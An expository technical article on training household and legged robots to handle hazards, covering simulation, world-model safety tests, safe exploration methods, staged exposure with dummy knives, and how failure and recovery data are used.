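Getting this far required randomly varying the simulated conditions so that reality would look like one more variation. Without one kind of variation, the real robot sometimes trembled near walls, which it had never encountered in simulation. Without another kind, which compensated for errors in the simulated motors, its head hit the ground as it ran. The trembling is a small but direct example of a policy acting badly in a state missing from its data, and He and colleagues could discover it only by running the robot.

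### Why a fall is easier to simulate than a cut

A legged robot consists of rigid parts joined by motors. If a four-legged robot has 12 joints, 18 numbers describe its pose: six for the body and one for each joint. Engineers know the weight and length of each part, and the feet touch the ground at only a few points. The main unknowns, such as friction, are few enough that a simulator can vary each one over a plausible range. He and colleagues reduced the robot's view of obstacles to 11 distances, which a network estimates from a depth camera, so the simulator doesn't have to draw walls or people realistically.

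A napkin has no fixed shape, so a simulator has to track points across the cloth. With points a centimetre apart, a 40-centimetre napkin needs about 1,700 points and 5,000 coordinates. How the cloth catches on the blade depends on friction and stiffness that nobody has measured. Spilled liquid splits and merges as it moves. To simulate a cut, the program also has to calculate when the material separates, which depends on the blade's sharpness, pressure and angle.

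No equation predicts how a person will react. The child might pull her hand back, freeze or grab the napkin, depending partly on how the robot's arm moves. A simulated child can follow a script or imitate recordings of real people, but a robot that practised under rules against tasks involving people will have few suitable recordings.

Checking the simulator is harder too. Engineers can check a simulated fall by letting the robot fall on a mat, and a simulated spill by using cold water instead of soup, but they can't check a simulated cut against a real child's hand.

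### Hazards in generated video

World models avoid some of these difficulties because they learn from recordings how scenes change, so engineers don't have to write equations for cloth or skin. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses one for safety tests. The researchers trained Veo 2, a video generator, further on robot recordings. It predicts what the robot's four cameras will show, given a starting image and a series of arm movements.

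An image editor creates each test by adding a hazard to a picture of the robot's table. The policy then acts within the generated video for eight seconds, and people judge the result. The researchers left out requests such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate safety check can reject those before the robot moves. They kept scenes where the danger depends on how the robot carries out an ambiguous or innocent request, which are most likely to get past such a check.

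In one simulated test, a robot asked to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. They don't report how many predicted dangers failed to occur in reality, or how many real dangers did not appear in the video, so the examples show that the method can find hazards but not how reliably.

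The video system has been tested more systematically on ordinary tasks. Over more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies, it ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. If the same is true of hazards, developers could use it to choose the safer of two policies, but not to estimate how often either would touch someone. The system still handles contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

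*SafeDojo* (2026) both trains and tests policies inside generated video. From one starting image, the policy generates 16 different attempts at a task, and a world model predicts the video for each. One network scores progress, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each step. Training then favours attempts with more progress and less risk than the others, using an adjustable penalty like SafeVLA's to balance the two.

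The risk score for an attempt is the average of its 16 most dangerous steps, which prevents a brief collision from being averaged away by many safe steps. Suppose an attempt lasts 200 steps, with a 90 per cent chance of contact on 16 of them and 1 per cent on the rest. The average over all the steps is about 0.08, below SafeDojo's limit of 0.2, while the average over the worst 16 is 0.9.

SafeDojo raised the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative when obstacles were near the target, as they had been in training. When obstacles were further away, in the arm's path, it did about as well as the best method without a world model.

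### When the world model has seen no accidents

SafeDojo's world model learned from 1,500 recordings for each group of tasks. Half of the recordings showed collisions, which came from a conventional physics simulator. If a fleet trained a world model only on its own screened recordings, the model would have few or no examples of the hazards that the screening rules exclude. It would have to generate accidents with little or no data to base them on, and the policy would then learn from those accidents. The simulated practice would therefore depend on the same data whose gaps it was meant to fill.

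The errors would probably make things look safer than they are. Yin and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both found this with world models whose data lacked failures. A policy that practised in such a model could learn that swinging a blade past a child does no harm, because the simulated child is never hurt. More practice would strengthen the habit, so practising in the model could be worse than not practising.

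Pretraining on general video should help, since ordinary footage contains plenty of falls and spills. But Google DeepMind filtered unsafe content out of Veo's pretraining data, and Choromanski and colleagues don't define "unsafe content." If the term includes injuries, the video generator was also trained on data with injury footage filtered out.

The problem is less serious for testing than for training. For a test, an image editor can place a hand beside the red block, and the model only has to predict that the gripper will reach the hand. A human judge can call that contact unsafe even if the model couldn't depict an injury. But to teach the robot to recover, the model must correctly predict the result of every response the robot might try, such as whether the cloth slips off the blade as the arm lowers it.

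A physics simulator can supply missing hazards that involve solid objects, because its equations of motion don't depend on whether anyone has recorded an accident. Simulated collisions can train a world model, as they did for SafeDojo. But Choromanski and colleagues note that soft objects, liquids and people are hard to simulate, and these are the cases where a world model would be most useful. For those, someone has to record at least some real examples, as Nakamura and colleagues did with 150 spilled bags of sweets.

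### Hazards nobody included

A simulator contains only the hazards that a person or a model put there. Zhang and colleagues' list of five includes a knife on an edge and a lit stove but no people. Language models can easily lengthen such a list, and Choromanski and colleagues used one to filter their generated scenes. But a danger that the designers didn't think of and the model didn't generate will still be missing.

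A task screen may do less damage when nobody anticipated the hazard. If nobody thought about a charging cable looped round the handle of a full cup, the simulator won't include it, but the screen won't have a rule against it either, so the robot may come across it during real practice. The screen does keep blades out of real practice, but a simulator can supply them. The worst-covered hazards are those that designers exclude from real practice and can't simulate well, such as a child reaching across the table.

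### Does avoidance carry over to real robots?

The results from legged robots are the most convincing, although He and colleagues ran the full system only 30 times across three sites. Even if all 30 runs had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Ahmed and Begum's 100 successes on a real arm are good evidence for tasks and disturbances close to those in the twin.

Zhang and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They tested a policy on a two-armed robot in a single picking task and published videos in which it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they reported no success or collision rates. They also converted the camera images into estimated object positions, so the policy didn't have to handle the difference between real and simulated images.

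*SafeDojo* provides the most relevant test for a fleet that keeps its task screen. Its real-robot data consisted of 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, and all its collision data came from simulation. On a real Franka arm, its method had the highest average rate of safe success across five tasks among the methods compared. This suggests that a robot can learn to avoid solid obstacles without hitting any in the real world.

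Kim and colleagues say the field still needs evidence that safety carries over from simulation to reality. Existing results mostly cover solid obstacles and missed grasps, and a policy that steers around a box may still fail to handle a blade in a napkin safely. To find out, engineers would have to test a real robot arm near a blunt knife and a dummy hand.

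## Can robots be brought closer to hazards in stages?

Engineers can use a blunt knife and a dummy hand for practice as well as for testing. In staged exposure, a robot starts far from danger, and engineers let it come closer as evidence of its competence grows. AutoRT's rule against sharp objects stayed the same throughout data collection. A staged rule would loosen as the robot's record improved, so its data could gradually include the situations that a fixed screen removes.

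### Widening the limits

Safe exploration is the study of how a learning system can try new things without causing harm. One of its basic methods is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) present in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt searches for the best setting of a system without trying any setting likely to score below a safety threshold.

Suppose a robot carries a knife past a mannequin hand, and engineers choose the planned gap between the blade's path and the hand. The score is the smallest gap that sensors measure during the run, and it must never fall below 10 centimetres. The engineers already know that a planned gap of 40 centimetres is safe.

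After each run, SafeOpt updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score for every setting and gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction. The range is narrow near settings the robot has tried and wider elsewhere. SafeOpt then accepts a new setting x′ as safe if

l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where x is a setting it has already accepted, l(x) is the lower end of the range there, d is the distance between the two settings and h is the threshold. L is the most that the score can change for each unit of change in the setting.

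Suppose L is 1.5 and the lower end of the range is always 4 centimetres below the planned gap. At a planned gap of 40 centimetres, the lower end is 36, so the robot may move (36 − 10)/1.5, or about 17 centimetres, closer. After a run at 23 centimetres, it may move another 6 closer, and after a run at 17, another 2. The steps keep shrinking, and the planned gap never falls below 14 centimetres unless further runs reduce the uncertainty.

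At each turn, SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the accepted settings that might be the best or might lead it to accept new ones. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the engineers choose in advance, every setting it tries is safe and it eventually comes close to the best setting it can reach. The proof requires the score to vary smoothly and L to be large enough. SafeOpt can't reach some safe settings. Passing the hand on its other side might be just as safe, but SafeOpt would never get there because all the settings in between would take the blade through the hand.

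The proof also needs very wide ranges. With ten trials and a 5 per cent allowance for error, the formula gives more than 200 standard deviations on each side of the prediction, even if the term for the function's complexity is only 1. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used 2 standard deviations when they tuned the controller of a small drone. They also dropped L and accepted any setting whose range stayed above the threshold. Their method started from settings that flew the drone safely but poorly, and it found better ones without a failure. If the model is right, a setting exactly at their limit has about a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is more acceptable for a drone in a laboratory than for a blade near a hand.

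SafeOpt suits a few settings, such as speed and distance, and could not tune all the weights of a vision-language-action model. Engineers could still use it to choose how close to a hazard a robot running such a model practises. They would have to keep the policy fixed during these trials, because each score applies only to the policy that produced it.

Engineers could adjust a learned runtime safety filter in a similar way. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained one in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* that replaces any action whose safety score does not exceed a threshold. In theory the threshold should be zero, but the learned scores are imperfect, and a higher threshold keeps the robot further from danger. For a simulated car, they searched for a good value and chose 67.38, which gave no violations in their tests. Engineers could start practice with a high threshold and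 lower it in steps.

### Avoiding both danger and uncertainty

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) combine a filter with limits that widen automatically. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, which they published in April 2026, starts with a definition of failure and some initial recordings, and then repeats four steps:

1. Seven neural networks learn to predict the robot's next state, and their disagreement measures uncertainty, as in UNISafe.
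2. A filter practises entirely inside this learned model. It earns 1 for every step in which the robot stays safe and the prediction stays reliable, and loses 100 when either condition fails. A small penalty for restricting actions discourages it from forbidding everything.
3. The policy practises in the actual environment, with the filter overriding its actions where necessary.
4. The new recordings improve the model near the edge of what it knew, so the next filter can allow more.

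Unlike UNISafe, the system built by Eisele and colleagues rebuilds its filter as the data grow. Much of its practice starts from near-hazard states inside the model. In the simpler of two test tasks, these states come 10 to 50 steps before a simulated failure. Failures increased when they removed the specially chosen starting states.

That task was a version of Cart-Pole in which the cart had to reach a goal far from anything in the initial recordings. The reliable region grew until it included the goal, and the system failed at most once along the way. The other task was to make a simulated two-legged walker go as fast as possible. Across both tasks, the system had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. It did better at Cart-Pole than the other methods designed for safety, and about as well as the best of them with the walker. A method that ignored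 safety did better than the system at both tasks.

The failure counts don't include the initial recordings, which took 30,000 steps for Cart-Pole and 4 million for the walker. A real robot making five decisions a second would have to move continuously for more than nine days to record 4 million steps. The limits also widened less for the walker, whose state consists of 17 numbers, and Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that expanding the limits in complex systems needs work. They ran no tests on a physical robot, and a robot arm with a camera is far more complex than the walker.

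The method is attractive for a fleet with a task screen because it needs no recorded accidents, only plenty of ordinary data and a definition of failure. But it measures uncertainty about how things move, and a sharp knife moves much like a butter knife. A model trained on butter knives might therefore assign low uncertainty to the sharp one, and the filter would keep the blade away from people only if the definition of failure required it.

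### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, let the robot work near danger but switch to a different policy when the risk gets too high. A task policy tries to do the job, and a recovery policy tries only to reduce the risk. A critic decides which of them acts by estimating the chance of a violation, such as hitting a wall or toppling a block:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (average of Q(s′, a′)).

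Here c is 1 if state s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later violations less weight. If Q for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

Suppose γ is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3 (both numbers are invented). If a violation is certain in six steps, Q is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, and the task policy stays in control. With five steps left, Q is about 0.33 and the recovery policy takes over. At five decisions a second, it has one second to avoid the violation. A larger γ would give more warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a value makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

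When the recovery policy takes over, the system records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had produced it. The task policy can then learn that proposing to swing the arm towards a wall leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

The critic needs examples of violations before practice starts. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle. For a task in which an arm lifts one block from between others, they added random movements near the blocks to make toppling likely. They collected 20,000 steps of such data for the block task, although 1,000 were enough. Skipping this preparation did much more harm than freezing the critic and recovery policy once practice began.

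A screened fleet has no such recordings for blades, so Recovery RL would need them from another source. It may not need many, though. At five steps a second, 1,000 steps is just over three minutes of recording, and a teleoperator could collect many times that with a blunt knife and a mannequin hand. A task seen through cameras would probably need more than the simulated blocks did.

Thananjeyan and colleagues score each method by its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. On this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated tasks. In the block task, the better version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations. But a ratio doesn't show how many violations a robot committed while learning. A robot with 90 successes and 9 violations scores 9.1, and so does one with 900 successes and 98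 violations. If each violation were a cut hand, the second robot would have caused 89 more injuries.

They also tested the method on a real surgical robot, which had to guide its tool to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The method's ratio was three times that of the next best method, over three training runs each. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot couldn't escape it.

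A more cautious approach does not require accidents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes algorithms that record the states from which a robot has already completed its task. The robot may explore beyond these states as long as it can probably return to them, and each new success adds to the record. This would suit a robot learning to carry a knife along gradually longer routes, but the robot would learn little about what to do once it can no longer return.

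### Lowering the stakes

Props let a robot make safety mistakes with little risk of harm. It can touch a mannequin's hand with a foam blade or drop a plastic pan of cold water onto a padded floor. These mistakes are useful only if the system registers them as harmful. Engineers could put a pressure sensor in the mannequin's hand, or coat the foam blade's edge with washable paint so that any contact leaves a mark. Without such a signal, the robot might learn that touching a hand with a knife is a harmless shortcut.

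The engineers would also have to change the task screen to specify which props were in use, because AutoRT's rules would presumably reject "pick up the knife" even if the knife were foam.

Speed limits reduce a robot arm's kinetic energy and its stopping distance. An arm moving at 0.1 metres per second has one twenty-fifth of the energy it has at 0.5, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. With the same braking and reaction time as before, it stops in about 1.1 centimetres instead of 7.5. The robot therefore has more time to respond to the same mistake.

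Force limits are less useful with a real blade. A limit that makes an empty gripper fairly safe may do little to make a knife safe, because a sharp edge concentrates the force. If the arm pushes with 5 newtons through a square centimetre of blunt plastic, the result is a light press. A sharp edge 1 centimetre long and a hundredth of a millimetre wide applies the same force to a thousandth of the area, which could easily cut skin.

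Slow practice also leaves a robot partly unprepared. At 0.1 metres per second, a policy could learn to wait until the hand is 2 centimetres away before reacting. At full speed, waiting that long would cause an injury. Engineers would have to raise the speed in steps as well, and repeat the tests after each increase.

### When a person takes over

In supervised exposure, the robot works near a hazard while a person watches and takes control before anything goes wrong. The person's movements then show how to get out of a state the policy itself reached, which is the kind of label DAgger requires.

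When a supervisor takes over, engineers cannot see what the policy would have done next. Suppose this happens in 40 of 1,000 runs and the blade never touches the mannequin's hand in any of the 1,000. Without the takeovers, the policy might have hit the hand in none of those 40 runs or in all of them, so its own contact rate could be anywhere from zero to 4 per cent. Engineers could narrow that range by recreating the state at each takeover in a simulator and letting the policy continue.

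Cautious supervisors also record less of the most useful data. If a supervisor always steps in when the blade is 20 centimetres from the hand, the recordings contain nothing closer. The supervisor may also react to something outside the camera's view, such as footsteps in the corridor. The recording then shows an ordinary table and a sudden stop, and a policy trained to copy it could learn to stop for no reason.

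People react more slowly than a runtime safety filter. If a supervisor takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres before the supervisor responds. At 0.1 metres per second it travels 5 centimetres, so close supervision works best when the arm moves slowly.

The robot can also ask a supervisor to take over. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest this for cases where the critic detects danger but the recovery policy is hard to train. An algorithm in Thananjeyan's thesis requests help when the policy is uncertain, but this works only if the policy is uncertain when the robot needs help. Ahmed and Begum's five copies of a policy tended to agree even when they were wrong, and a robot's policy may show as little uncertainty when the robot lifts the napkin with the knife inside.

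### A schedule for the knife

No published study seems to have taken a household robot through a full sequence of this kind, so the following schedule for the knife on the dinner table is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the robot practises | What engineers measure before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated knife | Lifting napkins with and without a knife inside, stopping, and putting the blade down | The real arm's stopping distance and camera delay, so that the simulated arm matches them |
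| Blunt dummy knife | The same tasks on the real arm, with a soft mannequin hand nearby | In simulation, how often the blade comes too close to a hand, how often the robot misses the blade, and how often it stops for a harmless napkin |
| Real knife at 0.1 m/s in an empty room | Lifting, carrying and putting down the knife | With the dummy, how often the robot drops it, lets it twist or touches the hand, and whether the cameras recognise a real knife |
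| Real knife at 0.1 m/s near a mannequin hand | The same tasks while the hand moves into the arm's path | With the real knife, drops, the direction of the blade, and its closest approach to a marked area where the hand will be |

Engineers can test how the policy responds to camera images of a real knife before the robot touches one. They clamp the knife to the table, switch off the arm's motors and see whether the policy proposes the same actions as it does for the dummy. If the actions differ, practice with the dummy has not prepared the policy for a real knife.

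Each stage also needs a pass mark. If a robot completes 300 independent runs without the blade coming too close, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that this would happen in fewer than about 1 per cent of such runs. The runs should start from states that the robot has not practised. If the blade does come too close, the engineers return to the previous stage, retrain the policy and start counting again, because the earlier runs tested the old policy. They should also repeat some tests from earlier stages in case further training has erased what the robot learned there.

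In the final stage, the mannequin's hand should move, because a real one would. At 0.1 metres per second, the arm needs a gap of about 11 centimetres, instead of the 28 calculated earlier for full speed. Nearly all of those 11 centimetres allow for the hand's movement. Engineers could begin with a much wider gap and use SafeOpt to reduce it. They would stay behind a barrier with a stop button, because the knife is real.

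### Where the schedule could fail

Stand-ins can teach a robot to respond to the wrong features. The obstacles in the surgical-robot experiment were all red, so a critic that had learned only to avoid red would have done just as well. A robot trained with a matt grey dummy blade might not respond to a shiny real one, and a robot trained with silicone hands might respond only to silicone. Nakamura and colleagues' sealed bag of sweets misled a policy in a similar way.

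Engineers can reduce this risk by varying the colour, shape and material of the props and by including harmless lookalikes, such as a spoon in a napkin. Tests with the clamped knife would reveal some of the remaining errors, but not those that occur only when the knife is moving, such as a heavy handle slipping through the gripper. The schedule includes a real knife in an empty room to catch those.

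The step from a mannequin to a person is harder to make safe. SafeOpt can extend its limits because it assumes that similar settings have similar results, but nobody can say how closely results with a mannequin on a motorised rail would match those with a curious four-year-old. Even if the two behaved identically, 300 clean runs would still leave a possible failure rate of up to 1 per cent. If each of 1,000 homes had one encounter a week between a hand and a carried knife, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about ten dangerous events a week. About 3,000 clean runs would reduce the upper limit to 0.1 per cent, or one dangerous event a week. The robot would therefore still need a runtime safety filter after completing the schedule, and its makers might reasonably decide that it should never carry a knife while anyone is within reach.

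Supervision also takes time. If a run and its reset take two minutes, 300 runs take 10 hours. One person could watch several of AutoRT's robots, but a robot with a knife probably needs its own supervisor. With three stages on the real arm, a list of 50 hazards would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person, not counting repeats after a failure. A company could afford that, especially because every robot of the same model could use the resulting policy. With 3,000 runs per stage, the same list would take 15,000 hours.

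## How should hazard and recovery data be chosen and used?

When a robot practices with a blunt knife and a mannequin hand, some recordings show the blade touching the hand. Others show a supervisor taking over and lowering the knife to the table, or the robot lifting a harmless napkin. Engineers have to decide which recordings to train on and what the policy should learn from each.

### What each kind of data can teach

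A recording of harm, such as a blade touching a hand, shows what to avoid but not what the robot should have done. Recovery data can teach the robot what to do because it starts in a bad or near-hazard state and shows a way out. Labelled scenes and instructions, such as a photograph of a blade sticking out of a napkin marked "unsafe to lift", teach the robot to recognise hazards. They are cheap to produce because nobody has to run a robot, but they contain no robot movements.

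The robot needs to recognize hazards as well as recover from them, because it may know how to put a knife down but fail to notice that it is holding one.

One recording can serve several purposes. If the blade comes close to the hand and a supervisor then lowers the blade, the first part shows what to avoid, the second part is recovery data, and labels on the images would help with recognition. Engineers should keep the recording from the first error onwards, because Kim and colleagues note that in long tasks an early mistake can have no effect until a later contact. For example, the gripper may close on the napkin well before any of the blade shows.

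### Why copying an accident teaches the accident

Imitation learning makes the recorded action more likely in the recorded state, even if that action caused harm. Suppose a hand enters the path of a moving plate in 40 recordings. The arm carries on and hits the hand in 30 of them and stops in the other 10. A policy that fits all 40 recordings perfectly will carry on 75 per cent of the time in this situation, whereas one that perfectly fits only the 10 stops will always stop.

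The table compares four ways of using the 30 collisions. It gives the chance that an idealised policy, which can fit each state separately, keeps moving towards the hand.

| Use of the collisions | Data also contain 10 stops | Data contain no stops |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every recording equally | 75% | 100% |
| Copy collisions at a tenth of the weight | 23% | 100% |
| Label actions good or bad, then ask for a good one | 0% | No example to follow |
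| Train only the critic on collisions | 0% | No example to follow |

A low weight doesn't help in the right-hand column, because the collisions are the only examples there and the policy fits them however low their weight. Real networks also learn from similar states, so a few bad recordings at low weight may do little damage among many good ones. The navigation study by Wang and colleagues matches the left-hand column, since its policy seemed to get worse when it copied the collisions.

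The last two methods keep the policy from copying the collisions, but they don't teach it to stop, which requires recovery data or a fallback written by an engineer.

### Crashing on purpose

An early drone experiment combined recordings of real collisions with a hand-written fallback. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a cheap hobby drone in 20 indoor environments. The drone picked a random direction, flew straight until it hit something, returned to its starting point and tried again. It crashed 11,500 times in 40 hours of flying. Its accelerometer marked the moment of each impact, so nobody had to find the crashes by hand.

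The researchers labelled images from the start of each flight as safe and images from just before impact as unsafe, and ignored those in between. They used the labelled images to train a classifier to predict whether the drone could safely fly straight ahead. They then let the drone fly using the classifier and collected new crashes where the classifier failed.

The classifier scores the whole camera image and its left and right parts. If the way ahead looks unsafe, a hand-written rule stops the drone and turns it towards the safer side until the way is clear. The engineers chose this response, so the drone learned only what to avoid from the crashes. A rule this simple works for a hovering drone, which can nearly always stop and turn, but it would not be enough for a robot that has to remove a knife from a napkin.

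In a corridor with a glass door, the drone flew an average of 27.9 metres before a collision. A program that steered by estimating depth from the camera image averaged 3.1 metres, and human pilots who saw only the drone's camera view averaged 84. In a hallway cluttered with chairs, the drone averaged 86.9 metres and the pilots 69.3. Each average comes from only five runs. Gandhi and colleagues also didn't compare their drone with one trained on a similar amount of safe human flying, so the results don't isolate the effect of training on crashes.

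These were real collisions of a kind that could injure someone, but the cost of each was negligible because the drone was light and its hull was replaceable.

### Labelling each action by its result

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, trains on nearly everything its robots do, including their mistakes, using a method called RECAP (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*). The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, a teleoperator takes over to correct a mistake. A critic then learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failed attempts.

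The system uses the critic to calculate each action's advantage, which measures whether things went better or worse than expected:

A = (reward over the next N steps) + V(state after N steps) − V(current state).

V is the critic's score for a state, and each step has a reward of −1. If the critic predicts success in 100 steps, V is −100. If it predicts 80 more steps after the robot has taken 10, the advantage of those 10 steps is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the robot instead drops a cup during those 10 steps and the critic then predicts 150 more, the advantage is −10 − 150 + 100 = −60.

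Actions above a threshold get "Advantage: positive" added to the policy's input, and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate both kinds of action and receives the positive label when deployed. Amin and colleagues label every human correction positive, which assumes that the teleoperator always acts well. They acknowledge that taking over is disruptive and that even experts vary in quality.

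RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and at folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. On an ordinary laundry task, the researchers also used the same robot data as RECAP to train a policy by weighting each action by its advantage. It succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than RECAP's policy.

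In the RECAP experiments, the robot failed at its tasks, but not in dangerous ways. Most box-assembly failures, for example, happened because the robot ran out of time. Spilled coffee comes closest to a hazard, but RECAP gives every failed attempt the same penalty, so spilling hot coffee counts as no worse than folding too slowly.

RECAP's reward for speed could even make a policy less safe. In the earlier example, carrying a plate close past the child takes 20 steps and going round her takes 40. If the recordings contain equal numbers of each and nobody gets hurt, the critic predicts 30 steps. Measured over the first 20 steps, the close pass has an advantage of 10 and the detour has an advantage of −10. With a threshold of zero, the robot would learn from the labels to pass close to the child. To prevent this, the people marking the attempts would have to count a near miss as a failure,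 or engineers would have to add a penalty for coming too close.

### Steering away from failures

A policy can also use its failures while choosing an action. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) train two action generators that share one vision-language model. One learns from successful attempts, including failures that a motion planner corrected, and the other from failed attempts by the robot's own policy.

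If the two generators' predictions at one step of refining a movement from noise are s (success) and f (failure), the system uses

s − λf, where λ = α(1 − cos θ).

Here θ is the angle between the two predictions and α is a constant. λ is zero when both generators predict the same direction, so the failures have no influence, and it equals α when the predictions are at right angles. This avoids steering the arm away from a movement just because failed attempts also began with it. For example, most attempts begin by reaching for the object.

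Across five simulated tasks, success averaged 56 per cent with successful demonstrations alone and 70 per cent with corrected failures added. Steering away from the failure generator's predictions further raised the average to 80 per cent. But in a separate test of two of the tasks, steering helped more than corrections. Steering without corrections raised success by 10 and 12 percentage points, while corrections without steering raised it by 5 and 7.

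When a real robot arm had to pick up a yellow cube, steering raised its success rate from 50 to 92 per cent over 50 attempts. The arm's failures were also harmless.

The formula has a weakness near hazards that the experiments did not test. Suppose the successful recordings show only harmless napkins, and the failures show a blade swinging towards a hand. When the robot sees the blade, the failure generator predicts the swing. The success generator was trained without blades, so it may predict the same swing, because the robot lifts every napkin that way in the successful recordings. The angle and the steering would then both be zero when the robot most needed steering. A few successful recordings of the robot stopping or lowering the knife would give the success generator a different action to predict.

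### Making recovery data in a simulator

Collecting recovery data with a teleoperator is slow because the operator has to set up a failure, correct it and reset the scene each time. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) generates the data automatically. Its program takes a correct movement in a simulator and disturbs one stage by shifting, rotating or temporarily freezing the arm. If the task then fails, the program pairs positions from the failed movement with positions on the correct path and calculates the action that leads from the first to the second. It replays each correction and keeps it only if the task now succeeds.

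This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for three tasks: picking up, pushing and stacking a cube. Lin and colleagues added about 56,000 examples without failures and trained a vision-language model on the whole set. The model works alongside an unchanged policy. Every ten steps, the model checks for a developing failure and, if it finds one, moves the arm before returning control to the policy.

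| Policy | Success without the corrector | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% |

Each figure comes from 75 attempts, so the π0-FAST gain amounts to three extra successes and could easily be chance. The corrector distinguished failures from successes 91 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for GPT-4o, an older general model from OpenAI. About 76 per cent of the test cases were failures, so a model that labelled every case a failure would have scored higher than GPT-4o.

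A separate corrector can help several policies without retraining them, but Lin and colleagues' corrector would be too slow for a blade near a hand. At five decisions a second, it would check every two seconds, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels a metre in that time. Its failures were missed grasps and misplaced cubes, none of them dangerous. Lin and colleagues say it can correct errors in the arm's movement but not problems with the objects, which would probably include a knife slipping out of its napkin.

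### Filming people instead of robots

People can correct a failure by hand much faster than they can steer a robot through the same recovery. For *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) filmed people wearing cameras on their heads and wrists as they corrected staged failures, such as a brush that had missed its tube or a cube that had missed its stack. They collected an average of 516.5 usable recoveries per person-hour by hand and 49 by teleoperation, including time for setup, resets and discarded attempts. Ordinary demonstrations were also about eight times faster to film than to teleoperate, so most of the time saved comes from not using a robot.

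A human hand moves differently from a gripper, so the robot doesn't copy it directly. From the human recordings, the policy learns when to correct and how large the correction should be, which the researchers summarise in four numbers. From a smaller set of robot recoveries, the policy learns the direction of the movement and how to handle contact. A separate output, called a gate, estimates whether the robot needs to recover and switches the correction on or off.

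The researchers started a real robot from failed positions 20 times in each of four tasks. The table shows how many of the 80 attempts succeeded. All versions also trained on 50 ordinary robot demonstrations.

| Additional training data | Successes from failed starts |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 300 human demonstrations | 0 |
| 300 human recoveries | 7 |
| 50 robot recoveries | 42 |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human demonstrations | 52 |
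| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries mixed in | 57 |
| 50 robot recoveries, 300 human recoveries with the gate and correction signal | 68 |

The two zeros are strong evidence that a robot may learn nothing about recovery from successful demonstrations, although the robot-only version was weak even from normal starts, completing only 30 of 80 attempts. Just mixing in human recoveries did little better than adding ordinary human demonstrations. Most of the benefit of the recoveries appeared only with the gate and the correction signal. Ge and colleagues trained each version once, so repeating the training might narrow the gap between 57 and 68.

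The staged failures were all harmless misses, and the tests used new examples of the same kinds of failure. Filming a person removing a blunt knife from a napkin would be just as quick, but someone would still have to record a robot doing it. At roughly the same total collection cost, 50 robot and 300 human recoveries gave 68 successes, while 20 robot and 600 human recoveries gave 60.

### Which hazards to choose

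Engineers could start with the most frequent hazard, the most severe one or the one their policy handles worst. In the invented example below, these three rules lead to different hazards. Expected harm is the product of the other three numbers.

| Hazard | Encounters per 1,000 hours | Chance of mishandling it | Harm each time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup slipping from the gripper | 200 | 0.05 | 1 | 10 |
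| Hand in the path of a plate | 40 | 0.05 | 20 | 40 |
| Glass bowl stuck to a wet cloth | 2 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 |
| Knife in a napkin | 1 | 0.6 | 200 | 120 |
| Pan of hot oil starting to tip | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 |

The cup ranks first by frequency, the oil by severity and the bowl by weakness. The knife ranks first by expected harm, although it leads on none of the other three measures. Expected harm is the most sensible of these criteria, but it depends on encounter rates, which are mostly guesses for rare hazards. If the oil tipped once per 1,000 hours instead of once per 10,000, its expected harm would rise to 500 and it would rank first. A sensible project would therefore collect some data for every severe hazard and allocate the rest of its budget according to expected harm.

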